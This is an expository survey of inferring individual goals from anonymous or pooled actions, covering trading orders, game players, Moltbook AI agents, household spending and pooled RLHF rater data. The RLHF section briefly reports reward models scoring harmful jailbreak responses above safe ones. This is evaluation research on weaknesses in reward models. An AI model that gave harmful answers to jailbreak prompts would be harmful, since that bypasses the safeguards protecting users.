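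## Anonymous market orders: actions with no agent attached

Every point on a stork's track comes from the same bird, and the methods that sort tracks by goal depend on this. Public data from a stock exchange don't show which orders come from the same trader. The American exchange NASDAQ sells a record of every order to buy or sell a share, with its price, size and time, but without the trader's name. Two orders in a row may come from one trader or from two with opposite goals.

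### What IRL loses without names

Regulators can see traders' names, and with names IRL works on markets much as it does elsewhere. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, inferred reward functions for individual traders in E-Mini futures, which are contracts on an American share index, and used them to classify the traders. *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, which uses the same kind of IRL on real market data, reports identifying traders with more than 95% accuracy.

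When orders are anonymous, an analyst who wants each trader's sequence of actions has to guess which orders belong together. If there are k strategies, each of n orders could have come from any of them, so there are kⁿ possible assignments. For 20 orders and two strategies, that is 2²⁰, or about a million. With 127 individual traders instead of two strategies, it is about 10⁴².

If each order depends only on the public state of the market, the analyst doesn't need to go through the assignments one by one. The probability of the data is then a product of 20 two-term sums, as it was for the shared car's unlinked turns. However, this probability may be the same for several quite different groups of traders.

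Traders also respond to things that only they can see. A dealer who has just bought 500 shares may sell them to reduce her risk, while another trader sells because he expects the price to fall. Their orders can be identical and arrive in the same market conditions. An analyst who knew which earlier orders were the dealer's could estimate how many shares she holds and so work out why she is selling.

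### Grouping orders by what explains them

Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, set themselves the more modest task of sorting anonymous orders by strategy. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a single model, the "world policy", to imitate the whole market. It predicts each order's size, price and direction from 29 features of the market at that moment, such as recent price changes and the gap between the best buying and selling prices.
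2. Explain each prediction by calculating how much each feature contributed to it.
3. Sort the orders into k groups with similar explanations, using k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres so that the orders lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.

The second step uses SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose the model puts the chance that the next order is a purchase at 50% with no information about the market, 70% given only that the price has been rising, 55% given only that the gap is wide, and 85% given both. The rising price adds 20 percentage points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its contribution is the average, 25. The wide gap adds 5 or 15, for an average of 10. The initial 50 plus these two contributions equals 85.

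Orders whose main contribution in the model comes from a rising price are close together, and many of them probably come from traders who follow trends. Feature contributions also share one unit, so k-means can compare features originally measured in dollars, shares or minutes.

However, SHAP explains the model's prediction, which depends only on the state of the market. Two orders placed in the same state get the same explanation, even if one is a purchase and the other a sale. At Ruth and Omar's junction, the model would predict a 50% chance of the coast road every time, so every turn would get the same explanation. K-SHAP therefore needs states that rarely repeat and a model flexible enough to fit individual orders. This may be why a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, worked far better as the world policy than a small neural network.

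### Simulated traders

Coletta and colleagues tested K-SHAP in ABIDES, a market simulator that records who placed each order. The simulated traders included:

- market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell;
- fundamental traders, who buy when the price is below their own estimate of the share's value;
- momentum traders, who buy when the recent average price is above a longer-term average;
- noise traders, who place orders at random.

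The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the groups match the true strategies. A score of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column is for a version of K-SHAP that compresses the explanations to two dimensions before grouping them.

| Simulated market | K-means on raw orders | Best other method | K-SHAP | K-SHAP, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
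| Three strategies, 127 traders | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Four strategies, 5,127 traders | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Five strategies, 157 traders | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Six strategies, 5,157 traders | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Patient and impatient traders, price bubble | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Patient and impatient traders, cyclical price | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

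K-SHAP beat the alternatives in the first four markets, but its groups were far from pure. Labeling each group by its most common strategy gives the right label for 77% of orders in the market with three strategies and 42% in the market with six. The markets with five and six strategies include three kinds of momentum trader that differ only in how far back they look. Coletta and colleagues gave K-SHAP the number of strategies. It did slightly worse when it had to estimate that number.

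They also tested K-SHAP on two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. With no information about the state, K-SHAP could not separate a player who always cooperates from one who always betrays. Given the round and the opponent's last move, it separated them perfectly. For a constant cooperator and a player who alternates between the two moves, its index was only 0.25, exactly the score for putting all betrayals in one group and all cooperative moves in the other. Half of the alternating player's moves look like the cooperator's, and only the sequence would show who made them.

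### Real orders

Coletta and colleagues tested K-SHAP on real data, using four days of NASDAQ orders for three stocks in January 2021. Nobody outside the exchange knows the true strategies, so they used two indirect measures. The first, utility, is the average proportional reduction in prediction error from training a separate model on each group instead of one model on all orders. The second, the silhouette index, is higher when orders are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The table compares K-SHAP with k-means and with EM K-Clustering, an IRL clustering method adapted to learn policies instead of rewards because the data contain no sequences.

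| Method | Utility, three NASDAQ shares | Silhouette, three NASDAQ shares | Match with true strategies, simplest simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on raw orders | 0.00 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.00 |
| EM K-Clustering | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| K-SHAP | 0.19 to 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.50 |

K-SHAP did not come first on either measure. Coletta and colleagues point out that each winning method in effect optimises the measure it wins, and they describe K-SHAP's results as a good trade-off. But the winner on each measure did badly in the simulation, where the truth was known, so a good score on either is weak evidence that a method has found real strategies. The NASDAQ results therefore don't show whether K-SHAP's groups correspond to kinds of trader.

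*ClusterLOB* (Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2025), a later method, leaves the same doubt. It sorted a year of anonymous orders for 15 NASDAQ shares into three groups and named the groups afterwards. The group whose orders were most closely related to price changes in the same half-hour became "directional", and the one most closely related to later changes became "opportunistic". The remaining group became "market-making". These rules would produce the same three names regardless of who had placed the orders. The groups did yield better trading signals, which was the aim.

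The names come from *Statistical predictions of trading strategies in electronic markets* (2024), which studied four shares on the Amsterdam exchange using data that identify each trading algorithm. For the most liquid share, only about a third of the algorithms registered as liquidity providers behaved as market makers, so even an official label can be a poor guide to what a trader does.

### From strategies to rewards

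K-SHAP groups similar behaviour but does not recover reward functions. Traders in different groups may have the same goal. Momentum and fundamental traders, for example, may both want only to make money but disagree about what predicts prices. The simulation's patient and impatient traders have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.01, so a method that separates them has detected a difference in how far ahead they plan, though they may still want the same thing.

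Running IRL on each group would not solve this. When Coletta and colleagues used K-SHAP to split the orders for one of the NASDAQ stocks into two groups, it mostly separated purchases from sales. An analyst who treated the group of purchases as one trader would infer a strong preference for buying, but those orders could have come from many market makers who were equally willing to buy or sell.

To infer rewards, the analyst would need at least a pseudonym that links each trader's orders over time, and an estimate of the trader's holdings. Orders also don't show when a trader looked at the market and chose to do nothing, which matters because softmax inference compares each choice with the alternatives. With linked orders, the analyst could use the mixture models that sorted the storks, but could still mistake different beliefs about prices for different goals.

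### Who deserves credit for a group's result

Some anonymous data still link some of an agent's actions to each other. An online game, for instance, may record everything a player did in one match but give the player a new identifier in the next. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) use such records to train agents that imitate only the players who help their group. They assume that each match has a score for the whole group, such as the number of soups two cooks deliver.

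Their measure of a player's contribution, the exchange value, is the average change in the group's score when that player replaces a randomly chosen member. Unlike the ordinary Shapley value, it only compares groups of the same size, so it also works for games like football that always have 11 players a side.

Suppose four cooks work in pairs. Asha adds four soups to any pair's total, Ben and Cleo add two each, and Dev adds none. Once every possible pair has worked together, the three pairs with Asha average 5.3 soups and the three without her average 2.7. Her exchange value is the difference, about 2.7. Dev's is about −2.7, and Ben's and Cleo's are zero.

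Now suppose the data are fully anonymous and contain two matches, Asha with Dev and Ben with Cleo. Both pairs made four soups. The scores don't distinguish Asha from Dev, so the analyst has to give them equal credit. More matches wouldn't help if every player had a new identifier each time, because each identifier would still appear in only one match.

The analyst can get the missing comparison from the players' behaviour. If Asha moves like players in other matches, the analyst can treat them all as one type of player seen in many matches. Suppose two players of her type make eight soups, a mixed pair makes four, and two players of Dev's type make none. Each player of Asha's type must then add four soups, and each player of Dev's type none. This works only if the mix of types varies. If every pair had one player of each type, every pair would make four soups, and the analyst would again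 have to credit both players equally.

Franzmeyer and colleagues group players by how often they take each action in common situations. They then adjust the groups so that the estimated exchange values differ as much as possible. If players' hidden contributions simply add up, this is equivalent to grouping players by those contributions. Finally, they imitate only players whose exchange value exceeds a threshold.

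They tested this in the video game *StarCraft*, using teams drawn from 200 simulated agents of varying skill, and imitated roughly the top third of the agents. The table compares the resulting scores with those from imitating every agent and from imitating all members of high-scoring teams.

| Battle | Imitate everyone | Imitate the best teams | Imitate the most valuable agents |
|---|---|---|---|
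| Two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| Six Hydralisks against eight Zealots | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Selecting individuals was best each time, but with five runs per method and standard deviations of about 1 to 2.4, its advantage over selecting teams was clear only in the second battle. On fully anonymous records of people playing *Overcooked*, selecting individuals scored 171 in one kitchen, compared with 163 for selecting teams and 153 for imitating everyone.

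An exchange value measures a player's effect on the group's score, not the player's goal. Some of the simulated cooks were deliberately obstructive and others merely made poor choices, but both kinds lowered the score.

### A named account with a hidden instruction

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, has the opposite problem. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, and each post carries an agent's name. But a person configures each agent with private instructions, so a post may reflect the agent's own choice or an order to write exactly those words.

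In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) call this the agent attribution problem. They conjecture that no observer can tell from a single post's text, timing, community, votes and replies whether a person directed it. They argue that for any post an agent might write unprompted, some private instruction would have produced the same post, and the observer never sees the instructions.

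The argument shows that an observer can't be certain which explanation is right, but it doesn't make the two equally likely. An instruction that could have produced a post may be one that hardly anybody would write. To estimate how likely each explanation is, an observer would have to know how often people give such instructions, and Moltbook's public data don't include that.

If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably wasn't following a new one. It could still be following a standing order to comment on any news of that kind. Zerhoudi and colleagues stress that a slow response proves nothing. Fast responses should also be rare, because most agents wait at least four hours between checks of the site. An agent on a four-hour cycle has about a 1 in 240 chance of checking in the minute after an event.

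In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this cycle to test whether people were influencing accounts' posts. An agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and a person's interventions should make them irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, then classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

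The threshold for autonomy is strict. Agents can decide not to post when they wake, and one that posts at random on half of its four-hourly visits would score 0.71 with no human involved. An operator could also imitate autonomy by sending instructions on a schedule.

Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li attributes to people returning before unattended agents. But Li also explains a high share of regular accounts over the first few days by saying that autonomous agents needed no reconnection and came back before people did. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the test less than it first appears to.

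Timing is better for linking accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. But their comments were unusually varied, so more than one person may have been involved.

Groups of accounts can also behave in measurably different ways. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked agents by signals such as reputation, a verified email address and a confirmed owner. The share of one-off participation was 52% in the bottom 40% of agents and 18% in the top 40%. This difference doesn't show which group takes more instructions, since a confirmed owner might direct an agent closely or leave it alone.

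An analyst who knew which posts in a sample were directed by people could estimate the share directed overall. Zerhoudi and colleagues' software flagged private information, such as an operator's identity, in 26.8% of posts. Suppose an experiment with known instructions found such disclosures in 10% of autonomous posts and 50% of directed ones. The directed share would then be (26.8 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 42%, and a post with a disclosure would have a 78% chance of being directed. Li suggests such experiments as future work, but they would not establish whose goal an undirected post reveals, because the agent's owner usually also wrote its personality description.

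## Household spending: only the group's total is observed

Household budget surveys usually record only how much the whole household spent on food, clothes, heating and so on, whereas each Moltbook post is recorded separately under an account's name. Economists want to know what each member of the household wants and receives, because one member can be poor even when the household as a whole is not.

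The few surveys that record individual spending suggest that equal sharing isn't a safe assumption. *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) reviews several of them. In Japanese couples, husbands' private spending averaged 77,650 yen a month and wives' 36,711. In Belgium, women's share of a couple's private spending was roughly 35% in the lowest quarter of couples and 61% in the highest.

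### One shopper or two

The unitary model treats a household as one agent with one utility function, which is the economists' counterpart of a reward function. The collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, gives each member a separate utility function. It assumes that the household reaches an efficient, or Pareto-optimal, outcome, in which neither member could gain without the other losing. The household then acts as if it maximised

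u₁ + μ × u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the members' utilities and μ, the Pareto weight, represents the second member's bargaining power.

Suppose Clara and Felix have a budget of 1. Clara would spend 60% of her own money on food, and Felix would spend 20% of his. With logarithmic utility functions and μ = 1, each gets half the money and the household spends 40% on food. If Felix's weight μ rises to 3, he gets three-quarters of the money and food falls to 30%. Their tastes and income haven't changed, but an economist using the unitary model would have to conclude that the household's preference for food had weakened.

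If μ never changes, the unitary model works perfectly. The household shops like one person who spends 40% on food, and you can't tell from its purchases that two people are involved. In practice, bargaining power seems to change. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales found in 1997 that when Britain began to pay child allowance to mothers, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's. In a unitary household, it wouldn't matter who received the money.

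Efficiency is also an assumption. Household members sometimes hide income from each other, and they may spend too little on shared goods if each decides separately how much to contribute. According to Cherchye and colleagues, detailed spending data from Kenya fit the efficient model much better than this kind of uncooperative model.

### Who ate the food?

An efficient household behaves as if its members first divided the money and then each spent their part as they liked. The sharing rule gives each member's share, which can depend on wages, income and bargaining power. The members don't have to follow the rule consciously.

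If the analyst knows only that Clara and Felix spend 0.4 of their budget of 1 on food, then

(Clara's share × her food fraction) + (Felix's share × his food fraction) = 0.4

The shares add up to 1, so this is one equation with three unknowns. The table shows three of the many solutions.

| Clara's share | Her food fraction | Felix's share | His food fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
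| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first two solutions differ in whether Clara or Felix likes food, and in the third Clara has only a quarter as much money as Felix.

Assignable goods can help. These are goods for which the analyst knows how much each member used, such as women's and men's clothing in many surveys. Suppose the survey shows that Clara's food cost 0.3, so Felix's cost 0.1. This rules out the second and third solutions. It also puts Clara's share between 0.3 and 0.9, because each of them must be able to afford their own food. But she could have a share of 0.5 and spend 0.6 of it on food, or a share of 0.4 and spend 0.75 of it. The analyst still can't tell how much Clara's larger amount of food reflects her taste for food and how much it reflects her share of the money.

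### What changes in wages reveal

A household's responses to changes in wages and income can help separate each person's tastes from their share of the money. Clara's leisure benefits only her, so in a model without shared goods, a rise in Felix's wage can affect her working hours only by changing her share. Suppose she works half an hour less a week when his wage rises by €1 an hour, and one hour less when the couple receives an extra €100 a week from other sources. The rise in his wage must then change her share by as much as an extra €50 a week for the couple would.

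Felix's hours provide a second equation of this kind, and the analyst can solve the equations by requiring all the responses to come from one sharing rule. The solution determines Clara's share up to a constant, so it shows how her share changes with wages and income but not its level. Cherchye and colleagues call this constant irrelevant to welfare because it cancels out of welfare comparisons, but it matters for counting the poor. *Sharing Rule Identification for General Collective Consumption Models* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2012) lists poverty lines among the calculations that require the level.

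Shared goods such as heating complicate the method, because a change in wages also changes how much the couple spends on them. Economists therefore look for distribution factors, which affect bargaining power without affecting tastes or the budget. Examples are divorce laws and the ratio of women to men in the local marriage market. With enough variation in such a factor, the analyst can compare couples who face different wages but spend the same amount on shared goods.

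Members of a household usually care about each other as well. Suppose Clara values Felix's utility half as much as her own, he cares only about himself, and μ is 0.5. The household then maximises u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.5u₂, as it would if she were selfish and μ were 1. Someone who sees only its purchases can't distinguish her kindness from his bargaining power. Chiappori showed that the method still recovers what each member wants for themselves, provided each cares how well off the other is but not how the other spends the money. It can't recover how altruistic they are. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated altruism levels by observing agents with different partners.

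### Ruling out impossible splits

The revealed-preference approach requires only that each household member choose consistently, without assuming a mathematical form for demand. Someone who picks one basket when another is affordable shouldn't pick the second at prices where the first is cheaper.

Suppose Clara and Felix buy only ten packets of tea in a week when tea costs 2 a packet and coffee costs 1. The next week the prices are reversed, and they buy only ten packets of coffee. A single shopper with consistent preferences wouldn't do this, because each week the other basket would have cost half as much. If Clara and Felix shared equally in both weeks, each would be just as inconsistent. If each packet goes to one person, the purchases make sense only if one member's share of the money more than doubled while the other's fell by more than half. For example, one share could have risen from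 20% to 80%, but the analyst couldn't tell whose.

In larger problems, the analyst considers every way of dividing the private goods. Both members use the same amount of a shared good, so the analyst divides its price instead. Each member's personal price, called a Lindahl price, is what that member would pay for a little more of the good, and the two prices must add up to the market price. The feasible set contains every division that leaves both members consistent, and it gives upper and lower bounds on each member's share.

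In the 2012 paper, Cherchye and colleagues applied this idea to 211 Dutch couples in which both partners had jobs. They treated leisure as a good priced at each person's hourly wage, and combined everything else the couple consumed into a single good. Without the consistency requirements, a woman's share could be anywhere from the value of her own leisure to that value plus all the couple's other consumption. The table shows how much the requirements narrowed this range.

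| Gap between the bounds on the woman's share | With consistency requirements | Without theory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.5 percentage points | 36.3 |
| Median | 5.2 | 36.2 |
| Largest | 53.3 | 53.9 |

The lower bound on the woman's share averaged 43.2% and the upper bound 54.7%, so women's average share was not far from half. Some couples were far less equal, including one in which the woman's share was between 22.1% and 25.6%.

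These results depended on which goods the researchers assumed could be shared. They treated each person's leisure as benefiting only that person and left open whether other consumption was private or shared. When they allowed leisure to be shared, the bounds were no longer useful. When they assumed all consumption was private, no sharing rule fitted the data. They also estimated one demand function from all 211 couples, so a narrow range for one couple depends on the assumption that couples with similar wages and incomes behave alike.

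A later extension can produce bounds from a single observation of each couple. It also assumes that the marriage market is stable, meaning that nobody would be better off single and no two people would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

### Assuming that tastes are similar

Analysts can also use what they know about other people's tastes. If single women like Clara spend 60% of their money on food, single men like Felix spend 20%, and neither figure changes when they move in together, then the couple's 40% means they split their money equally. Living together also saves money, since one heater can warm two people. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel developed a method to estimate both the saving for each good and the sharing rule from data on singles and couples.

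Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur found a way to do without singles, who are scarce in many poor countries. It uses an assignable good, usually clothing, and looks at how spending on it changes as households become richer. Suppose that each time a household's budget doubles, women's clothing rises by 0.6 percentage points of the budget and men's by 0.4. If everyone responds to having more money in the same way, the difference must come from the shares:

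woman's share = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

The calculation also assumes the shares don't depend on the size of the budget. If clothing always took the same fraction of everyone's money, both changes would be zero and the method would fail.

The main risk is that tastes differ in a way the method assumes they don't. Suppose the share of their own money that women spent on clothing rose by 1.2 percentage points each time that money doubled, while men's share rose by only 0.8. An equal split of the household's money would then produce the same data, and the method would wrongly infer that women and men had different amounts. An alternative version lets women, men and children respond differently but assumes that each group responds in the same way whether the family has one child or several.

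Measured poverty can change a lot depending on whether researchers assume equal shares or estimate them. In Malawi, with a poverty line of $2 a day, the poverty rate was 91% under the assumption of equal sharing. With the shares that Dunbar, Lewbel and Pendakur estimated, the rates were about 60% for men, 85% for women and more than 95% for children.

### A check against observed sharing

Researchers can rarely compare such estimates with the truth. Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti (2021), in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation and Individual Poverty*, did so using a 2004 survey of 1,039 households in Bangladesh. Fieldworkers spent three full days with each household and weighed what every person ate. They also asked who had used other goods. From these records, Bargain and colleagues calculated each person's actual share of private spending (about two-thirds of total spending) and compared it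 with the collective model's prediction.

They also tested the model's assumptions. If a household is efficient, distribution factors can affect its purchases only through the sharing rule. So if a change in the wife's share of income affects her clothing twice as much as a change in her control over education spending, it must also affect her food twice as much. The data were consistent with this. Shares also varied little with the household's budget, by at most two or three percentage points between the poorest and richest households.

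The assumption of similar tastes passed the tests for clothing but often failed for food, perhaps because many families grow some of their own. But the clothing results are not very secure. The analysis of parents and children covered only 701 families, so the tests could have missed moderate differences in taste. In an earlier version, *Validating the Collective Model of Household Consumption Using Direct Evidence on Sharing* (2018), the assumption that men and women respond alike clearly failed for couples with two children.

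Using clothing, the model predicted average shares reasonably well and detected that boys received more than girls. It also came close to the true poverty rates of men, women and children, whereas the usual household-level method understated poverty among the poorest people, who were mainly children. The predicted distribution of individual resources didn't fully match the actual one. In the 2018 version, the model predicted the split between parents and children better than the split between the parents, and it overstated women's poverty and understated men's.

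This is encouraging evidence about how households divide their spending, but weaker evidence about what each member wants. The method estimates each member's share without recovering their full preferences, and the comparison leaves out shared goods, which members may value very differently.

### When a group counts as an agent

The unitary model can fail when bargaining power shifts, but some groups behave like a single agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test for agents in general. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

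In the simplest example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse can learn this, it will change direction, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe won't adapt if someone widens the pipe, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

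Further experiments can reveal the agent's goal. The mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. It therefore cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. The test also attributes two decisions to the same agent if both respond to the same goal variable.

This last step causes trouble when agents have opposite goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If the number of bicycles is the only goal variable, Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats the two opponents as one agent. Giving each opponent a separate variable doesn't fit a causal model either, because the two variables would be linked logically, not causally. Jørgensen and colleagues instead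 define goals as functions of the variables, so two agents can have opposite goals for the same variable.

Jørgensen and colleagues also criticise the earlier treatment of actor–critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither aims at the reward itself, yet the system as a whole pursues it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also describe the pair as a single agent that maximises reward but, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, gave no argument for this.

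Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does, including after someone changes the situation. The simple model, which treats the group as one agent, must give the same result as the detailed model of the members for every change the simple model covers. They proved that the one-agent description of the actor–critic system meets this standard. For example, if an action starts to bring less reward, the critic lowers its prediction and the actor avoids the action, as a single reward-maximiser would.

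As in IRL, a constant utility function fits any behaviour, so any group could qualify. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes when its circumstances do.

They then measured how well the one-agent description fits different ways of voting. In a simulation, five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, each voted on how much to pollute. They changed how much individual citizens valued pollution and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's utility function. The table compares the resulting predictions with the assumption that pollution stays at its original level.

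| Voting method | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method chooses the level with the highest total value and charges voters for their effect on others, which gives them a reason to state their preferences honestly. Its good result is unsurprising, since adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of exactly the form the researchers assumed for a country. The random dictator method lets one randomly chosen citizen decide. Its poor result might mean that such a country isn't an agent, or only that the network failed to learn the right translation.

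Like a country that uses the first method, a household with a fixed μ maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, so an analyst can predict its response to new prices by treating it as one agent. If wages or child allowances also change μ, one fixed utility function will generally not be enough. Even when the one-agent description is accurate, it covers only the household's combined goal. For example, Clara and Felix's household would still spend 40% on food if they had equal shares and Felix were the one who liked it.

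## Chatbot raters: pooled judgements from people who want different things

Companies that train chatbots pay many people to compare answers, then usually combine the judgements as if they came from one person. Rating data include every choice but usually not who made it, whereas a household survey gives only a total.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), each rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to predict these choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The reward model usually assumes softmax choice at temperature 1, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, A's score is higher by 1. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for the rater, so it treats two people who consistently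 disagree like one person who chooses erratically.

### Scores as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or even the day of the week. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

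Training adjusts each answer's score until the predicted share of wins matches the actual share, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted share, the answer that wins more often ends up with the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters get 1 more unit of utility from answer A than from answer B, the other 40% get 10 fewer, and everyone picks the answer that suits them. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its score is about 0.4 higher than B's. But switching from B to A lowers average utility by 3.4, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If the 40% lost only 1 unit, A would be better on average, and the comparison data would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking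 by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the grants.

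Raters' errors can reduce the problem. If the raters in the first example made softmax choices at temperature 1, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time because they only slightly prefer it, and the 40% would almost never pick it. A would then win 44% of comparisons and lose overall. But if the majority gained 3 from A instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons while still lowering average utility by 2.2.

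*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on the damage when raters make softmax choices and utilities lie between 0 and 1. The best option's average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by at most a factor of

[(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))]²

where β is the inverse temperature. The factor is about 1.2 at β = 1 and 25 at β = 10, so the worst case is much worse with careful raters.

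The winner of a Borda count can also depend on options that nobody ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins seven individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two.

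*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the Borda result as the standard account of RLHF. It suggests that the Borda count, a voting rule that favours broadly acceptable options, may be one reason chatbots can seem like "the safe average".

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so that

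P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list.

A controversial answer can be identified by its similar win rates against weak and strong opponents. Suppose a weak answer has a mean score of −2, a strong one has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A middling answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the weak one 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation were 5, it would beat the weak one 65% of the time and the strong one 35% of the time.

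To test DPL, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model receives the combined data without labels showing which criterion each rater used.

The researchers then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. In the table, the jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful response above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model's scores matched raters' preferences on ordinary prompts. The cautious versions of DPL score each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range instead of the average.

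| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, list of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

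The improvement comes from the cautious scoring. With average scores, both DPL models rated harmful responses above harmless ones more often than the standard model did. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

DPL detected that the combined data mixed two objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, the share from differences between answers was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the result for mixed objectives in one version and for a single objective in the other, the share is hard to interpret without a comparison.

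DPL cannot show who disagrees. A wide range of scores could come from two groups with opposite goals, from people who understood the instructions differently, or from one group that chooses erratically. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous comparisons show which of two answers the group prefers on balance, but not why people disagree. If two explanations predict the same split on every question, no number of these comparisons can distinguish them.

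*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no estimator of a broad standard type can reliably measure how much people differ in their preference for one answer over another. DPL estimates this by assuming a form for the distribution and treating the scores of the two answers as independent, although the same person judges both.

### How much identities help

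An anonymous identifier for each rater would link that person's choices. In the softmax version of the first example, the analyst would soon see that some raters pick A most of the time and others almost never do. But it would still be hard to measure how much the minority loses, because a person who loses 10 from A picks it only once in about 22,000 comparisons. Comparing A and B with answers of intermediate value would help, because raters make enough errors on smaller differences for the analyst to measure those differences and add them up.

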